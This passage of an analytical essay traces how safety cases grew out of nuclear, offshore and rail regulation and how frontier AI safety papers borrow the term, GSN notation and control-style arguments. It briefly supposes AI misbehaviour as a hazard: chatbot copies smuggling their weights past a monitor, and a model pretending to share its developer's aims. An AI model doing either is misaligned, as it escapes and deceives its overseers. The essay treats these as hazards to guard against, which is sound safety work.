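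The reply is convincing about accidents. Suppose a typical installation has a major accident once in 1,000 years, and a new method halves that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need to observe about 47,000 installation-years with the method and as many without it. With 200 installations in each group, that would take about 235 years.

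It is much less convincing about the claim that a notation helps people find mistakes. Researchers could plant ten flaws in a safety argument, give half the reviewers a GSN version and the other half a prose version, and count how many flaws each group found. If prose readers found 50 per cent and GSN readers 60 per cent, the same statistical standard would require about 384 chances to find a flaw in each group, or roughly 40 reviewers with ten flaws each. The real number would be higher, because some reviewers tend to find many more flaws than others. This is a sizeable study, given that Cheng and colleagues recruited nine people from 45 invitations, but researchers could run it without waiting for an accident.

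Even a good experimental result for a notation would not solve the problem on the Nimrod. An experiment on diagrams can measure how much a notation helps reviewers who read the argument attentively because researchers asked them to. On the Nimrod, the people responsible for checking the safety case approved reports that they had not read, or had not read carefully. The safety case needed a reviewer outside the project who had to read it and could reject it.

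## How notation researchers have told the history

Papers on safety arguments often open with a short history, and some of these histories go almost directly from an industrial disaster to a diagram. Feakins and colleagues observe that AI researchers justify safety cases by their use in industry. AI researchers merge the history of the law with that of the notations, but the developers of GSN and CAE and their colleagues did this too, in some cases years before anyone proposed safety cases for advanced AI.

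### The first papers were about cost

In 1995 Wilson and colleagues opened their paper with the growing complexity of systems and increasingly stringent certification standards. These were making safety cases larger and more expensive, so the York group wanted to re-examine how and why engineers build them. Like the other early papers, theirs does not begin with disasters.

Bishop and Bloomfield began their 1998 paper with existing obligations. Standards required explicit safety cases for military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power, and a company that could not satisfy its regulator faced a serious commercial risk. Bishop and Bloomfield did not mention an accident. In their account, the law already required safety cases when research projects developed a better way to write them, and some standards later adopted parts of that method.

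They did stretch the term in one place, by counting two documents as equivalent to a safety case. One was the "technical file" that European rules require for machinery. Most manufacturers keep this file and show it to the authorities on request, so nobody has to accept it before the machine goes on sale. The other was the "accomplishment summary" for aircraft software, which the certification authority does examine, but which is based on guidelines whose own argument is unstated.

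### Piper Alpha, Clapham and GSN

Kelly's 2003 paper on safety case management opens with Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail crash. The Clapham crash killed 35 people in London in December 1988, after a wiring mistake during resignalling work stopped a signal from turning red. Kelly wrote that such accidents had prompted people to reconsider how they managed safety, and that the standards introduced afterwards were a "step change" from prescriptive rules. He cited HSE's guides to the offshore regulations of 1992 and the railway regulations of 1994.

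This is accurate for the offshore industry. But nuclear licensing, which also relies mostly on goals, was more than twenty years old when Piper Alpha burned. The railway regulations took effect as the government was breaking up British Rail for privatisation, so Clapham was probably not the only reason for them.

Kelly's argument from the accidents to GSN depends on how he explains the accidents. He thought the underlying problem was that designers and operators had "failed to demonstrate a systematic and thorough consideration of safety". If the problem was a missing demonstration, a better way of setting out demonstrations looks like the remedy. The paper then discusses what makes a good safety case, gives an example of a badly written one, and introduces GSN.

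The trouble on the night of the Piper Alpha accident was that staff did not know a valve was missing, and Cullen recommended a regulator that would judge the operator's demonstration of safety. By contrast, Kelly's paper treats the regulator mainly as a reader who has to follow the argument, and it describes submitting an early safety case to "the customer (regulator)". That description fits the Ministry of Defence, which buys its equipment and can reject a poor safety case under the contract, but HSE does not buy the platforms it regulates.

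Kelly's list of GSN's uses includes railway resignalling on the Dorset coast, the kind of work that went wrong at Clapham, but no oil platform. The University of York names offshore oil and gas among the industries that adopted GSN from 2008 onwards. Its example is a 2009 conference paper about a driller's cabin, published 21 years after Piper Alpha.

Kelly's later teaching slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), include a page headed "A Brief History of Safety Cases". Kelly adds the Windscale fire to the list of accidents and wrongly dates both Piper Alpha and Clapham to the 1990s, perhaps because he was thinking of Cullen's report and the regulations. This small error puts the accidents in the same decade as GSN and makes the sequence look quicker than it was.

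### What the inquiries recommended

Richard Hawkins of York shortens the history further in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. In one sentence, he writes that safety cases developed in response to disasters, notably Windscale, Flixborough and Piper Alpha, and mentions a recommendation, meant to prevent similar catastrophes, that a safety case should "explicitly argue" the system's safety. The next paragraph introduces GSN and CAE as ways of making such arguments clear.

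This sentence fits the three accidents to different degrees. Windscale did lead to safety cases for nuclear designs, but engineers wrote those as narratives, and the idea of an explicit argument emerged roughly twenty years later, with the computers planned for Sizewell B. The safety reports that followed Flixborough and Seveso had to cover certain subjects but could present the reasoning in any form.

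Hawkins's sentence fits Piper Alpha best. Cullen wanted operators to demonstrate that they had identified and controlled the major hazards, and "argue" is a fair paraphrase of "demonstrate". The sentence can also be read as saying that only the Piper Alpha inquiry made the recommendation. Even then, people who work with GSN use "explicitly argue" in a technical sense, to mean setting out each claim and its support step by step. Cullen's first recommendation was about what the operator had to show and to whom.

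Hawkins gives the safety case two beginnings. His introduction starts with Windscale, but a few pages later he refers to "the very foundation of the safety case concept" and cites the Piper Alpha inquiry. He also writes that all safety argument notations build on Toulmin's model, but the developers of CAE describe their work as somewhat independent of it.

### Six decades of what?

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes an outline, drawn in GSN, for arguing that an AI system is safe in its setting. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli, Hawkins and their five colleagues, including John McDermid, who helped to develop GSN, write that safety cases have been an accepted means of assuring safety-critical systems for six decades, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors.

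Sixty years before 2025 is 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act, so the figure is right for nuclear power. The defence standards that Kelly quotes in his 2003 paper date from 1996 and 1997, and the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, appeared in the early 2010s. The sources cited for the sentence are Kelly's thesis from the late 1990s, an Adelard paper from 2000 and a review from 2016, all written after the first three of the six decades.

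Two sentences later, the paper says that safety cases "consist of a structured argument, supported by a rigorous body of evidence". Anyone reading the passage quickly will credit structured arguments with six decades of use, about twice their age. A later passage in the paper corrects this impression by giving research on safety cases a span of "over three decades".

Its section on history is more careful. It begins with the nuclear industry in 1965, then describes how goal-based regulation with safety cases spread to offshore oil after Piper Alpha and to the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail crash. It ends with high-rise housing, which followed after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. This is a history of regulation, though it describes the 1965 step as part of a shift towards goal-based regulation that became general policy only after the Robens Report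 of 1972.

Notation researchers cite two works to explain why regulators set goals and leave the means to operators. One is a 2004 paper by Bishop and colleagues. Its abstract uses "goal-based" to describe a way of writing the safety case, in which the writer makes claims and supports them with arguments and evidence. A reader who follows the citation to learn about goal-based regulation will first find a method of argument with the same name.

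### One talk, three starting points

Stroud (2026) tells the history in *Assurance Cases*, a set of slides for a meeting of dependable-computing researchers on 6 May. He represents Adelard, the consultancy behind CAE. He introduces the history with George Santayana's remark that those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it, then gives three different accounts of where safety cases came from.

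In the first account, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 created a need to justify safety with evidence, and safety cases developed from that need. But the Act did not require safety cases, and nuclear operators were already writing them. In the second, the "original concept" follows Cullen's report on Piper Alpha. The law predates that report by 25 years. The explicit argument is also older than the report, and Stroud's colleagues Bloomfield and Bishop connect it with their work on Sizewell B.

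The third account is a table in Stroud's slides, labelled "according to ChatGPT", in which safety cases "emerge" in the 1990s and bring "explicit justification". The offshore regulations, the railway regulations, GSN and Adelard's manual all arrived in that decade, so a person or chatbot summarising the history by decade can easily mistake them for a single development. Stroud may have corrected some of this when presenting the slides.

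### Accounts that keep practice and research apart

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins separate the two histories most clearly, in their paper questioning the evidence for safety cases. They limit its historical section to safety case *research* and label it that way in the heading. They write that the practice of developing safety cases has its roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, while "the conceptual basis was established in the 1990s", above all at York and Adelard.

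They then name the sources of the research, none of which is an industrial accident. The researchers drew on Toulmin's work on informal logic. GSN and CAE also reflected two trends in software engineering, the move towards graphical models and the use of goals to define what a system must do. Readers who want the industrial history, with its accidents and standards, are referred to Haddon-Cave's review and to Bloomfield and Bishop, among others.

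The phrase "conceptual basis" slightly overstates what the 1990s contributed. Long before then, nuclear licensees and their inspectors were already working with the concept that the licensee justifies the operation and the inspector decides whether the justification is adequate. The 1990s added a theory of the safety case as a structured argument. The sentence also omits the work on Sizewell B. But a reader who takes it literally will still learn that the nuclear industry wrote safety cases for decades without the theory.

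Because the authors keep the histories apart, they also judge the research by its own results. They report that engineers have published very little about reusing argument patterns, and that it is still unclear how widely industry will adopt modular safety cases, which divide a large argument into connected parts. They add that York researchers had already discussed automation and formal logic in 1995, and that two more decades of work had produced no new theoretical understanding.

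Other accounts make the same distinction more briefly. Bishop and colleagues put the obligation before the method, writing that most regulations and guidelines for critical systems require a documented case, and that people "increasingly" make this case with claims, arguments and evidence. Bloomfield and Bishop begin their 2010 history with computer systems in the late 1970s and the nuclear industry's influence on how engineers assured them. Rushby also puts narrative safety cases before structured ones.

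The University of York states that before GSN, industry relied "almost exclusively upon narrative text" to communicate safety arguments, which makes clear that safety cases came first. York's account, written for an assessment that rewarded success, is less balanced about the Nimrod review. It quotes the review's praise of GSN as a useful way to present a complex safety argument but leaves out Haddon-Cave's complaint about oversized charts.

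### Why the short version survives

Habli and Hawkins both helped to write the careful passage about the 1950s and the 1990s as well as the paper with the six decades, so they clearly know the difference between the two histories. The most likely explanation is that they treated the history in the introduction as a formality. Readers don't consult a paper on GSN for the history of Piper Alpha, and Hawkins's method for building a safety case would work equally well without his first paragraph. He is also frank about poor practice, and uses the Nimrod as his main example.

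The researchers had good reason to mention regulated industries, because they wanted to improve the documents those industries produced. Kelly describes a plant at Sellafield that British Nuclear Fuels designed largely separately from its safety case. When the safety department received the finished proposal, it found hazards that made a convincing case impossible. An expensive redesign had other serious problems, and the company got an acceptable design only on the third redesign, when it considered the safety case from the start. Kelly also notes that Sizewell B needed separate safety cases before loading fuel, first generating power and supplying the national grid. Engineers who know such projects do not need every introduction to tell them that the document goes to a regulator.

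The two histories are also causally linked. Accidents led to laws, the laws led companies to write very large safety cases, and researchers developed notations because those safety cases were hard to read. The short version links the accidents directly to the notations and omits the laws and the large safety cases.

Habit seems to explain the association with famous disasters better than marketing does. The association could help to sell courses and software. York has taught GSN since 1995, and it reported in about 2013 that Adelard had licensed its safety case tool to 3,000 users. But Bishop and Bloomfield, who had a commercial interest in 1998, did not mention disasters, and some of the most severe criticism of the evidence comes from York.

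### What a reader from another field would take away

A newcomer who reads only Hawkins's introduction and that of the BIG Argument could reasonably conclude that a developer that writes a structured argument is adopting a safety measure with a long history of preventing disasters. The reasoning would be that a safety case is a structured argument, that inquiries into major accidents recommended safety cases to prevent more of them, and that several industries have relied on safety cases for six decades.

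Each premise is partly true, but "safety case" changes its meaning between them. The first concerns structured arguments, which are about thirty years old. The second concerns documents that operators must submit to a regulator. The third is true only of nuclear licensing.

The newcomer would also miss the regulator's power to refuse. Kelly's 2003 paper, Hawkins's paper and the BIG Argument omit it from their historical passages, and Stroud's slides mention only that offshore operators must submit a safety case. Bishop and Bloomfield, who told no disaster stories, came closest to describing it in 1998, with their example of the Canadian reactor that started late because of its software assessment.

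Confusing the two histories can also make regulation look worse than the evidence warrants. The BIG Argument reports that critics have found a lack of robust evidence for safety cases "as a regulatory approach", and cites Leveson, Graydon, and Rinehart and colleagues. Leveson did write about regulation, but Rinehart and colleagues studied assurance cases as an engineering practice, and Graydon's hypotheses compare forms of argument. Their findings don't show whether a regulator with the power to refuse makes an industry safer, but a newcomer could read the sentence as a judgment of the offshore and nuclear regimes.

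## How the main frontier AI papers describe safety cases

Later work on safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly builds on two papers from 2024. Feakins and colleagues report in their 2026 critique that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, both use these papers to define a safety case. Mistakes about nuclear or offshore regulation in either paper can therefore reach many readers who have never seen a safety case from those industries.

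### A method of presenting evidence

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) aims to make vague demands for evidence of AI safety more specific. Researchers and lawmakers were asking developers for this evidence without explaining what it should look like. A bill in California, for example, called for a "positive safety determination" that ruled out hazardous capabilities. The paper proposes safety cases, "a method of presenting safety evidence used in six industries in the UK".

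That description fits an argument notation better than a legal regime. British nuclear and offshore operators also present evidence in their safety cases, but they must, because a regulator can stop them from operating.

Clymer and his co-authors wrote their own definition instead of adopting one from a standard. They define a safety case as a rationale that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe if the developer deploys it in a specific setting. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability of a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. They limit this definition to their own document and accept that others may apply the term to other harms, such as bias.

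The method has six steps, modelled on techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers work through the ways each part of a system can fail. The developer describes the system and its setting, lists unacceptable outcomes, justifies any assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and assesses the risk from the parts acting together.

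Suppose a company runs millions of copies of a chatbot, and one unacceptable outcome is that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, leave its servers. The company first has to justify its assumption that outsiders cannot steal them. It then asks whether one copy, watched by a monitoring program, could smuggle the weights out, and finally whether many copies could do so by cooperating.

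Clymer and colleagues sort safety arguments into four kinds, which they illustrate with reasons a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber might be an infant (inability), in jail (control), or someone who does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service might vouch for the diamond's safety (deference). They expect developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as AI systems become more powerful.

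To build an inability argument, a team of experts first lists the ways people or the system itself could cause a catastrophe. The experts then design safer "proxy tasks" that any system capable of causing one should manage, such as answering more than half of a set of questions on bioweapons correctly. The developer trains the model on those tasks and shows that it still fails. The argument does not hold if the training did not bring out everything the model can do, or if outsiders think of a method the experts missed. The paper therefore recommends a margin of safety, which developers can measure with easier versions of each task. It rates sixteen arguments of all four kinds for practicality, strength and scalability, and none gets full marks on all three.

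So far this is research on how to construct an argument, like the work at York and Adelard. Clymer and colleagues also summarise safety cases in York's notation, GSN. They write that they do this "following UK standards", and their source seems to be the 2021 GSN standard. But that standard is voluntary, and no British safety case regime requires operators to follow it.

### Where the six industries come from

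The six industries come from *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), in which Sujan, Habli and colleagues examined what healthcare organisations could learn from British industries with more experience of safety cases. Experts on each industry wrote quick literature reviews between January and March 2011, and other experts checked them.

The researchers chose five established safety-critical industries and added car manufacturing because it had "recently begun to show an interest". They looked only at the parts of each industry where safety cases played an important role. The number six therefore reflects the design of the review, which covered several quite different arrangements.

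| Industry | Where the requirement came from | Who could turn the case down |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Licensing under the 1965 Act | The regulator |
| Petrochemical | Offshore and onshore safety regulations | The regulator, by refusing acceptance offshore or prohibiting operation onshore |
| Railways | Regulations of 1994 and 2000, in force until 2006 | For train operators, the company controlling the track, which reviewed and approved their cases |
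| Defence | Defence Standard 00-56 and the Ministry of Defence's own safety rules | The ministry, as the customer and its own regulator |
| Civil aviation | Rules for air traffic services, but not for certifying aircraft | The regulator of those services |
| Cars | ISO 26262, an international standard | Nobody, under the standard alone |

Only the nuclear and petrochemical industries clearly had a safety case regime with an outside regulator when the experts wrote their reviews. The railways' regime had ended five years earlier. In the car industry, the study found neither published evidence nor agreement that safety cases had real value for a company already following ISO 26262's safety process.

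Sujan and colleagues also report that industries adopted safety cases because people thought it plainly better to write down the reasoning about safety than to leave it implicit, rather than because of evidence that they worked. They found no empirical evidence that regulation built on safety cases works better than regulation without them. One study found that British rail safety continued to improve steadily through privatisation, but the safety case rules arrived at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. A 2010 study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand reported that the industry still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach, which is evidence of opinion rather than effectiveness.

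Clymer's paper claims only that the six industries use safety cases, not that safety cases made them safer. The cited study supports that claim, except for the railways. But its advice to newcomers is at least as relevant to AI companies as its list of industries. The study recommended that healthcare use safety cases mainly to set out risks, and not as a regulatory tool for demonstrating acceptable safety, because healthcare had little experience with them and its safety management was less mature. It also warned that the freedom of a goal-setting regime calls for strong review, which an understaffed regulator will struggle to provide.

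The study offers some support to a company that wants a safety case for its own purposes. According to Sujan and colleagues, Lord Cullen's report on Piper Alpha emphasised that a safety case should first assure the operator that its systems are safe, and only second satisfy the regulator. But Cullen also recommended that a regulator accept each case, so he did not conclude that the operator's own assurance was enough.

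### What Clymer and colleagues ask of regulators

The same paper recommends that regulators set lower maximum probabilities for worse outcomes, as in the risk tables used in aviation, and publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, as Britain's nuclear regulator does. Auditors would monitor each system after release, and regulators would revoke its certification if new evidence undermined the case. Developers would need a reassessment to keep a system running beyond the agreed period.

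Clymer and colleagues recommend putting AI systems "on trial". An independent team of experts would write a *risk case* against the system, and the evaluators would read it beside the developer's safety case before deciding. The proposal is based on the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration, where outside experts discuss the evidence and vote. Clymer and colleagues took the term "risk case" from Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod accident. They also cite Leveson's concern that evaluators may not notice when a safety case leaves out an important danger.

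These recommendations assume that someone outside the company can refuse approval. The paper's definitions are less strict, because an "evaluator" can be a regulator or an industry committee, and a committee may have no legal power over the companies it evaluates. The six steps and four kinds of argument would work the same way with either type of evaluator.

### A definition from defence purchasing

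In October 2024, Buhl, Sett and three colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published *Safety cases for frontier AI* for a policy audience. The paper defines a safety case as a structured argument backed by evidence, a definition taken from the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-56.

The paper's definition replaces the standard's "safe" with "safe enough" and drops the requirement that the case be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". In defence, the Ministry of Defence decides whether a supplier's case meets that requirement. A footnote in the paper explains that the ministry requires a safety case for all the equipment it buys, but the definition doesn't mention a buyer.

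Buhl and colleagues name nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles as precedents, and cite three works. Two of these, a paper by Sujan and colleagues and a 2012 report from the Health Foundation, a British charity, review six safety-critical industries and the emerging use of safety cases in healthcare. They appear to report the same study, since Habli and colleagues describe Sujan's work as funded by the Health Foundation. The three citations therefore probably represent only two independent sources. The study covered the car industry in general, and its findings were about ordinary vehicle electronics, so it offers little evidence about driverless cars. For those, Buhl and colleagues elsewhere cite a safety case method that the driverless car company Waymo published for its own vehicles.

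In the paper's short history, safety cases emerged after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s led people to question the use of design rules to assure safety. This account fits offshore oil and the railways, but nuclear safety cases are older.

### Company use and regulation

After covering the history, Buhl and colleagues separate the two traditions more carefully than most of the notation researchers do, with one section on what companies could do voluntarily and the next on what a regulator could require.

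The benefits the papers list for companies come from structured argument. Writing out the reasoning can expose gaps. It also shows what else changes if a safeguard stops working, and helps people who disagree find exactly where they differ. Senior managers who do not know a system well can see why a test result matters. The papers also list the extra work involved, which is documentation and, for companies that do not already do so, managing risk to a high standard.

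The paper's section on regulation compares safety cases with specific rules, in effect comparing goal-setting law with prescriptive law. Safety cases allow new methods and make developers, who usually know more than regulators, responsible for finding good ones. But outsiders find it harder to scrutinise a long, technical and partly secret document than a public rule. The outcome also depends on the regulator's judgement, which makes favouritism possible. The paper concludes that safety cases suit frontier AI because adequate rules are hard to write and slow to change, and because there are only a few developers, all of which can afford them. Regulators could still turn well-understood practices into rules as the technology develops.

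One of their options, which has no equivalent in the offshore regime, is for a government to make developers submit safety cases without giving the regulator power to restrict a release. Officials would learn how companies manage risk, and could gain the power to refuse releases later if the evidence showed that models posed a serious risk.

The paper is less consistent about who reviews a company's case. Its summary says that an independent third party typically reviews it, while the main text says the reviewer may be internal or external. It advises developers to commit not to deploy future generations of models until a safety case has passed internal review, and treats outside review as something to work towards. It also warns, citing Haddon-Cave and Hopkins among others, that errors and bias can seriously affect safety cases unless a capable body reviews them. The advice on internal review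 is risky, as the Nimrod safety case shows, because the project team and its own adviser approved that case without reading it properly.

The paper's illustrative safety case shows how much such a reviewer would have to judge. It sets the acceptable risk of an event that kills at least 1,000 people at less than 1 in 10 million a year. Nobody could establish this by observation, because it would take about 46 million years of operation without such an event to be 99 per cent confident that the rate was that low. The example therefore relies on claims about what the model cannot do, plus an allowance for improvements over the following year, after which the developer would need a new case. Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough.

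They acknowledge, citing Habli and colleagues, that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective. They add that such evidence is hard to produce and that practitioners mostly believe in safety cases. Yet a few pages later they call safety cases "an effective and scalable way" for a company to assess a system. They argue, reasonably, that a single argument can combine many kinds of evidence and that the method does not tie the developer to any one kind of test. This is a reason to expect safety cases to work, but there is still little empirical evidence that they do.

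### Does a regulator approve the case before granting a licence?

In their section on regulation, Buhl and colleagues name nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemical installations, and railways as three areas where safety cases are common. According to the paper, the regulator in each area "must approve a safety case before granting a license" for building or running a facility. The laws they cite differ from this description and from each other.

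The sentence is closest to right for offshore platforms. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, nobody may operate a production installation until the competent authority has accepted its safety case. But acceptance is not a step towards a licence, which a separate licensing authority handles. The competent authority has to inform the licensing authority if an operator no longer has the capacity to meet its legal duties. Before building, the operator only has to send a design notification and doesn't need an accepted safety case.

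Onshore, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the operator of a site with large quantities of dangerous substances to send the authority a safety report before construction and again before operation. The operator must not start either stage until it has received the conclusions of the authority's examination. Under regulation 22, the authority must either send those conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit operation. The authority does not approve the report or grant a licence based on it.

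For the railways, the paper cites the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000 as if they were still in force. Regulation 34 of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006 revoked them in full. A company still needs permission to run trains on the main line, but it now needs a safety management system and a current safety certificate instead of a safety case.

In Britain's nuclear industry, conditions attached to the site licence require safety cases, so much of the work is done after the licence is granted. The American nuclear rule that the paper also cites concerns a "final safety analysis report", which is part of an application.

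The broader point still holds, because in all these industries a public authority can prevent an unsafe operation, but the details matter to anyone drafting an AI law. Under a law modelled on the offshore regulations, a developer could not release a model until the regulator had accepted its case. Under one modelled on the onshore regulations, the developer would wait for the regulator's conclusions and could then go ahead unless the regulator prohibited it. The onshore approach gives an overstretched regulator less to sign off, but the regulator has to act to stop a release.

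### The AI Security Institute's post

The British government's AI Safety Institute (AISI), which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced its research on safety cases in 2024. Its post *Safety cases at AISI* quotes the definition in Defence Standard 00-56, then uses AISI's own shorter definition, which covers training as well as deployment.

Like the nuclear regulator, AISI does not insist on a notation. It treats GSN and CAE as options and thinks they can help with incomplete or partly structured arguments, but it is "not sure how much structure is appropriate" for AI. Whatever the structure, it expects most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments. It does not suggest that British practice consists of drawing diagrams.

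The post also states that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2024. The institute planned to write "sketches" instead, using guesses in place of the missing results, so that other researchers could look for flaws. A sketch might specify, for example, whether the experts trying to defeat a safeguard may keep adjusting their attack until it works.

The institute planned to be a research hub that would advise, host discussions and carry out "informal evaluation" of safety case sketches. The post does not mention any power to reject a developer's case, though readers used to nuclear regulation might expect a government body to judge companies' safety cases.

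### The critique from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan examined how both 2024 papers use industrial precedent. Habli comes from safety engineering, has researched safety cases for years and co-wrote the six-industry study. Morgan belongs to York's law school.

The papers argue that developers should use safety cases for frontier AI because safety-critical industries have used them and offer useful techniques that can carry over. They add that this precedent does not support the conclusion if none of the relevant techniques carry over.

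Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is about timing. Safety engineers begin a safety case when design begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service, but much of the AI literature is about whether a finished model is safe to release. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because aircraft did not crash in tests. An AI developer would similarly have to justify its choice of training data and methods, for example by showing how it limited the model's knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

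This complaint applies more to Clymer's paper, which concentrates on deployment and mentions only in passing that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues give a full page to safety cases over a system's lifetime, and advise developers to sketch the case when planning a training run. The complaint's force also depends on the argument, because how a developer made a model matters much more when the claim is that a capable model *will not* cause harm than when the model really cannot cause serious harm.

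The condition is easy to meet. Clymer's six steps follow an established engineering method, and AI researchers use GSN and CAE. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature. Their argument is therefore best read as one of degree, that the precedent lends less support the more AI practice departs from it.

They also overstate the claims they criticise. They write that both 2024 papers rely on industries having used safety cases "successfully", but the passages they quote mention only that industries used them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little evidence of success, and cite Habli's own work to support this.

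### Which techniques would carry over

Feakins and colleagues want to transfer techniques from safety engineering to AI. Developers would identify hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest, record them in a log and state the remaining risk. For weapons knowledge, a developer might accept that it cannot remove all such material from its training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and add another safeguard because refusal training is imperfect. A "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

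The result feeds into a GSN argument. The paper's example has the top goal that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it addresses two hazards: weapons capabilities and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, during deployment and after release. This answers the paper's complaint about timing well, because an argument that left out development would have a visible gap.

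An AI company could adopt all of this without any of the law. In a safety case regime, the duty holder's decision to accept a risk is not final, because the regulator can disagree. In this example, the company that wants to release the model could also be the risk owner, and nobody else has to agree. Feakins and colleagues say that governance is important and underpins safety cases in other industries, but they leave it to future research. Their energy industry example is the 1992 offshore regulations, which they describe as current, although Britain has replaced them twice.

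Their use of the ALARP test shows how much the missing regulator matters. They point out that even a negligible chance of human extinction seems to create an infinite risk, because the harm is so large. They think ALARP eases this problem because a risk owner who considers further measures grossly disproportionate might deploy the system anyway.

The test, as British regulators apply it, would probably make release harder. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1 in 1 million chance of killing eight billion people, saving 8,000 lives on average. HSE's offshore principles use £1 million for each life and a factor of six for gross disproportion, so the developer would have to adopt the safeguard unless it cost more than £48 billion. HSE also treats some risks as unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. A company applying the test to itself could choose a lower probability or a smaller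 factor, and no inspector would challenge its figures.

They similarly ask whether a flaw in a model's goals counts as a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage, and who decides. Offshore regulations define a major accident, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves what counts as a hazard.

### Replies to the critique

Clymer, Buhl and their co-authors do not appear to have published a reply, but some of the critique's other objections have answers in the older sources.

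Feakins and colleagues reject the suggestion in Clymer's paper that regulators should turn safety cases into "hard standards", because safety cases are meant to be flexible and specific to their setting. But offshore law already makes part of each case rigid, since an operator commits an offence if it departs from certain procedures in its accepted case. Those procedures bind only the operator that proposed them, whereas a hard standard would bind every developer, including any whose systems it did not suit.

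They also object to risk cases because Haddon-Cave meant them to replace safety cases and the Ministry of Defence rejected them. The history is correct. But Haddon-Cave mainly wanted the developer to write the same document with a different attitude, while Clymer and colleagues want a different team to write a second document. The Nimrod safety case lacked serious outside scrutiny, and the second document would provide some. The ministry's decision to keep the term "safety case" is not a reason to reject that proposal.

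Another criticism is that an AI safety case in the CAE style supports a claim directly with evidence, with no argument between them. This is a fault in CAE, which requires a justification for each step, but GSN would allow the direct link.

The critique also discusses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who doubts that safety cases are useful at all. He argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This answers his objection about evidence but does not fully answer the one about reasoning, because the writer of a safety case still starts from the conclusion that the system is safe, as Haddon-Cave and Leveson both complained.

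### What AI companies have borrowed, and what the law requires

AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case", its definition from defence and the idea of a structured argument. In 2024, AISI reported that Anthropic's sketch of its policy for a future, more dangerous level of AI included "affirmative cases". Google DeepMind's framework required a "safety case with red team validation" at one of its levels of protection, with a team of testers trying to break the safeguards. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues still listed both companies as including safety cases in their frameworks.

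Buhl and colleagues explain how a safety case can support a *safety framework*, which is a company's general policy for managing the risks of its models. A framework might state that a model is safe to release if it stays below certain capability thresholds. The safety case would have to show that a particular model is below them and why staying below them makes it safe. By 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, and four had done so when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

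These frameworks resemble parts of a safety case regime on paper. Feakins and colleagues compare the companies' capability levels with *safety integrity levels*, which specify how reliable a safety function must be. Safety integrity levels are usually based on industry standards, whereas AI companies choose their own levels under voluntary commitments and can revise them.

As of December 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union makes a company wait for a regulator to accept a safety case before it releases a frontier model. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to check whether developers have met such a duty. But the Act does not require a safety case, and developers do not need approval before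 putting such a model on the market.

An offshore operator breaks the law if it starts production without an accepted safety case, however safe the platform is. An AI company that releases a model without the safety case it promised to write breaks its own policy, which its board can then change.

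## An AI reference page that credits notations with accident records

Neither of the main 2024 papers on AI safety cases credits an argument notation with an industry's accident record. The "AI Safety Cases" page on LongtermWiki, which puts notations and accident records in the same table, comes close to doing so in the version archived in February 2026. LongtermWiki is a reference site about AI risk from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit that produces much of the text with AI language models. The page is much weaker evidence of what the field believes than the field's research papers, and the researchers are not responsible for the page's mistakes.

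The table lists industries that use safety cases and gives a safety record for each. It lists nuclear power with CAE and total reactor accidents, and civil aviation with GSN and a fall in fatal accidents since 1959. For offshore oil, it gives a 90 per cent fall in fatalities from 1988 to 2018. Someone choosing a method for an AI company could easily conclude that CAE made reactors safe and GSN made flying safe.

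A reader can test each row by asking whether the industry used the notation in those years, whether a safety case regime was in force, and what else changed.

### Nuclear power

When Adelard's manual appeared in 1998, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 9,000 of their about 20,000 reactor-years to date (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). Two of the three worst accidents at nuclear power stations had already happened, at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986. The third, at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, destroyed reactors that had started up in the 1970s. Even in Britain, CAE has never been a licence condition.

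Britain's safety case regime was in force throughout this period, but it covers only nine of the more than 400 power reactors now operating worldwide. Other countries also make operators justify their plants to a regulator, usually in a safety analysis report. The worldwide totals might therefore be evidence about nuclear licensing in general, but they cannot isolate the effect of British law.

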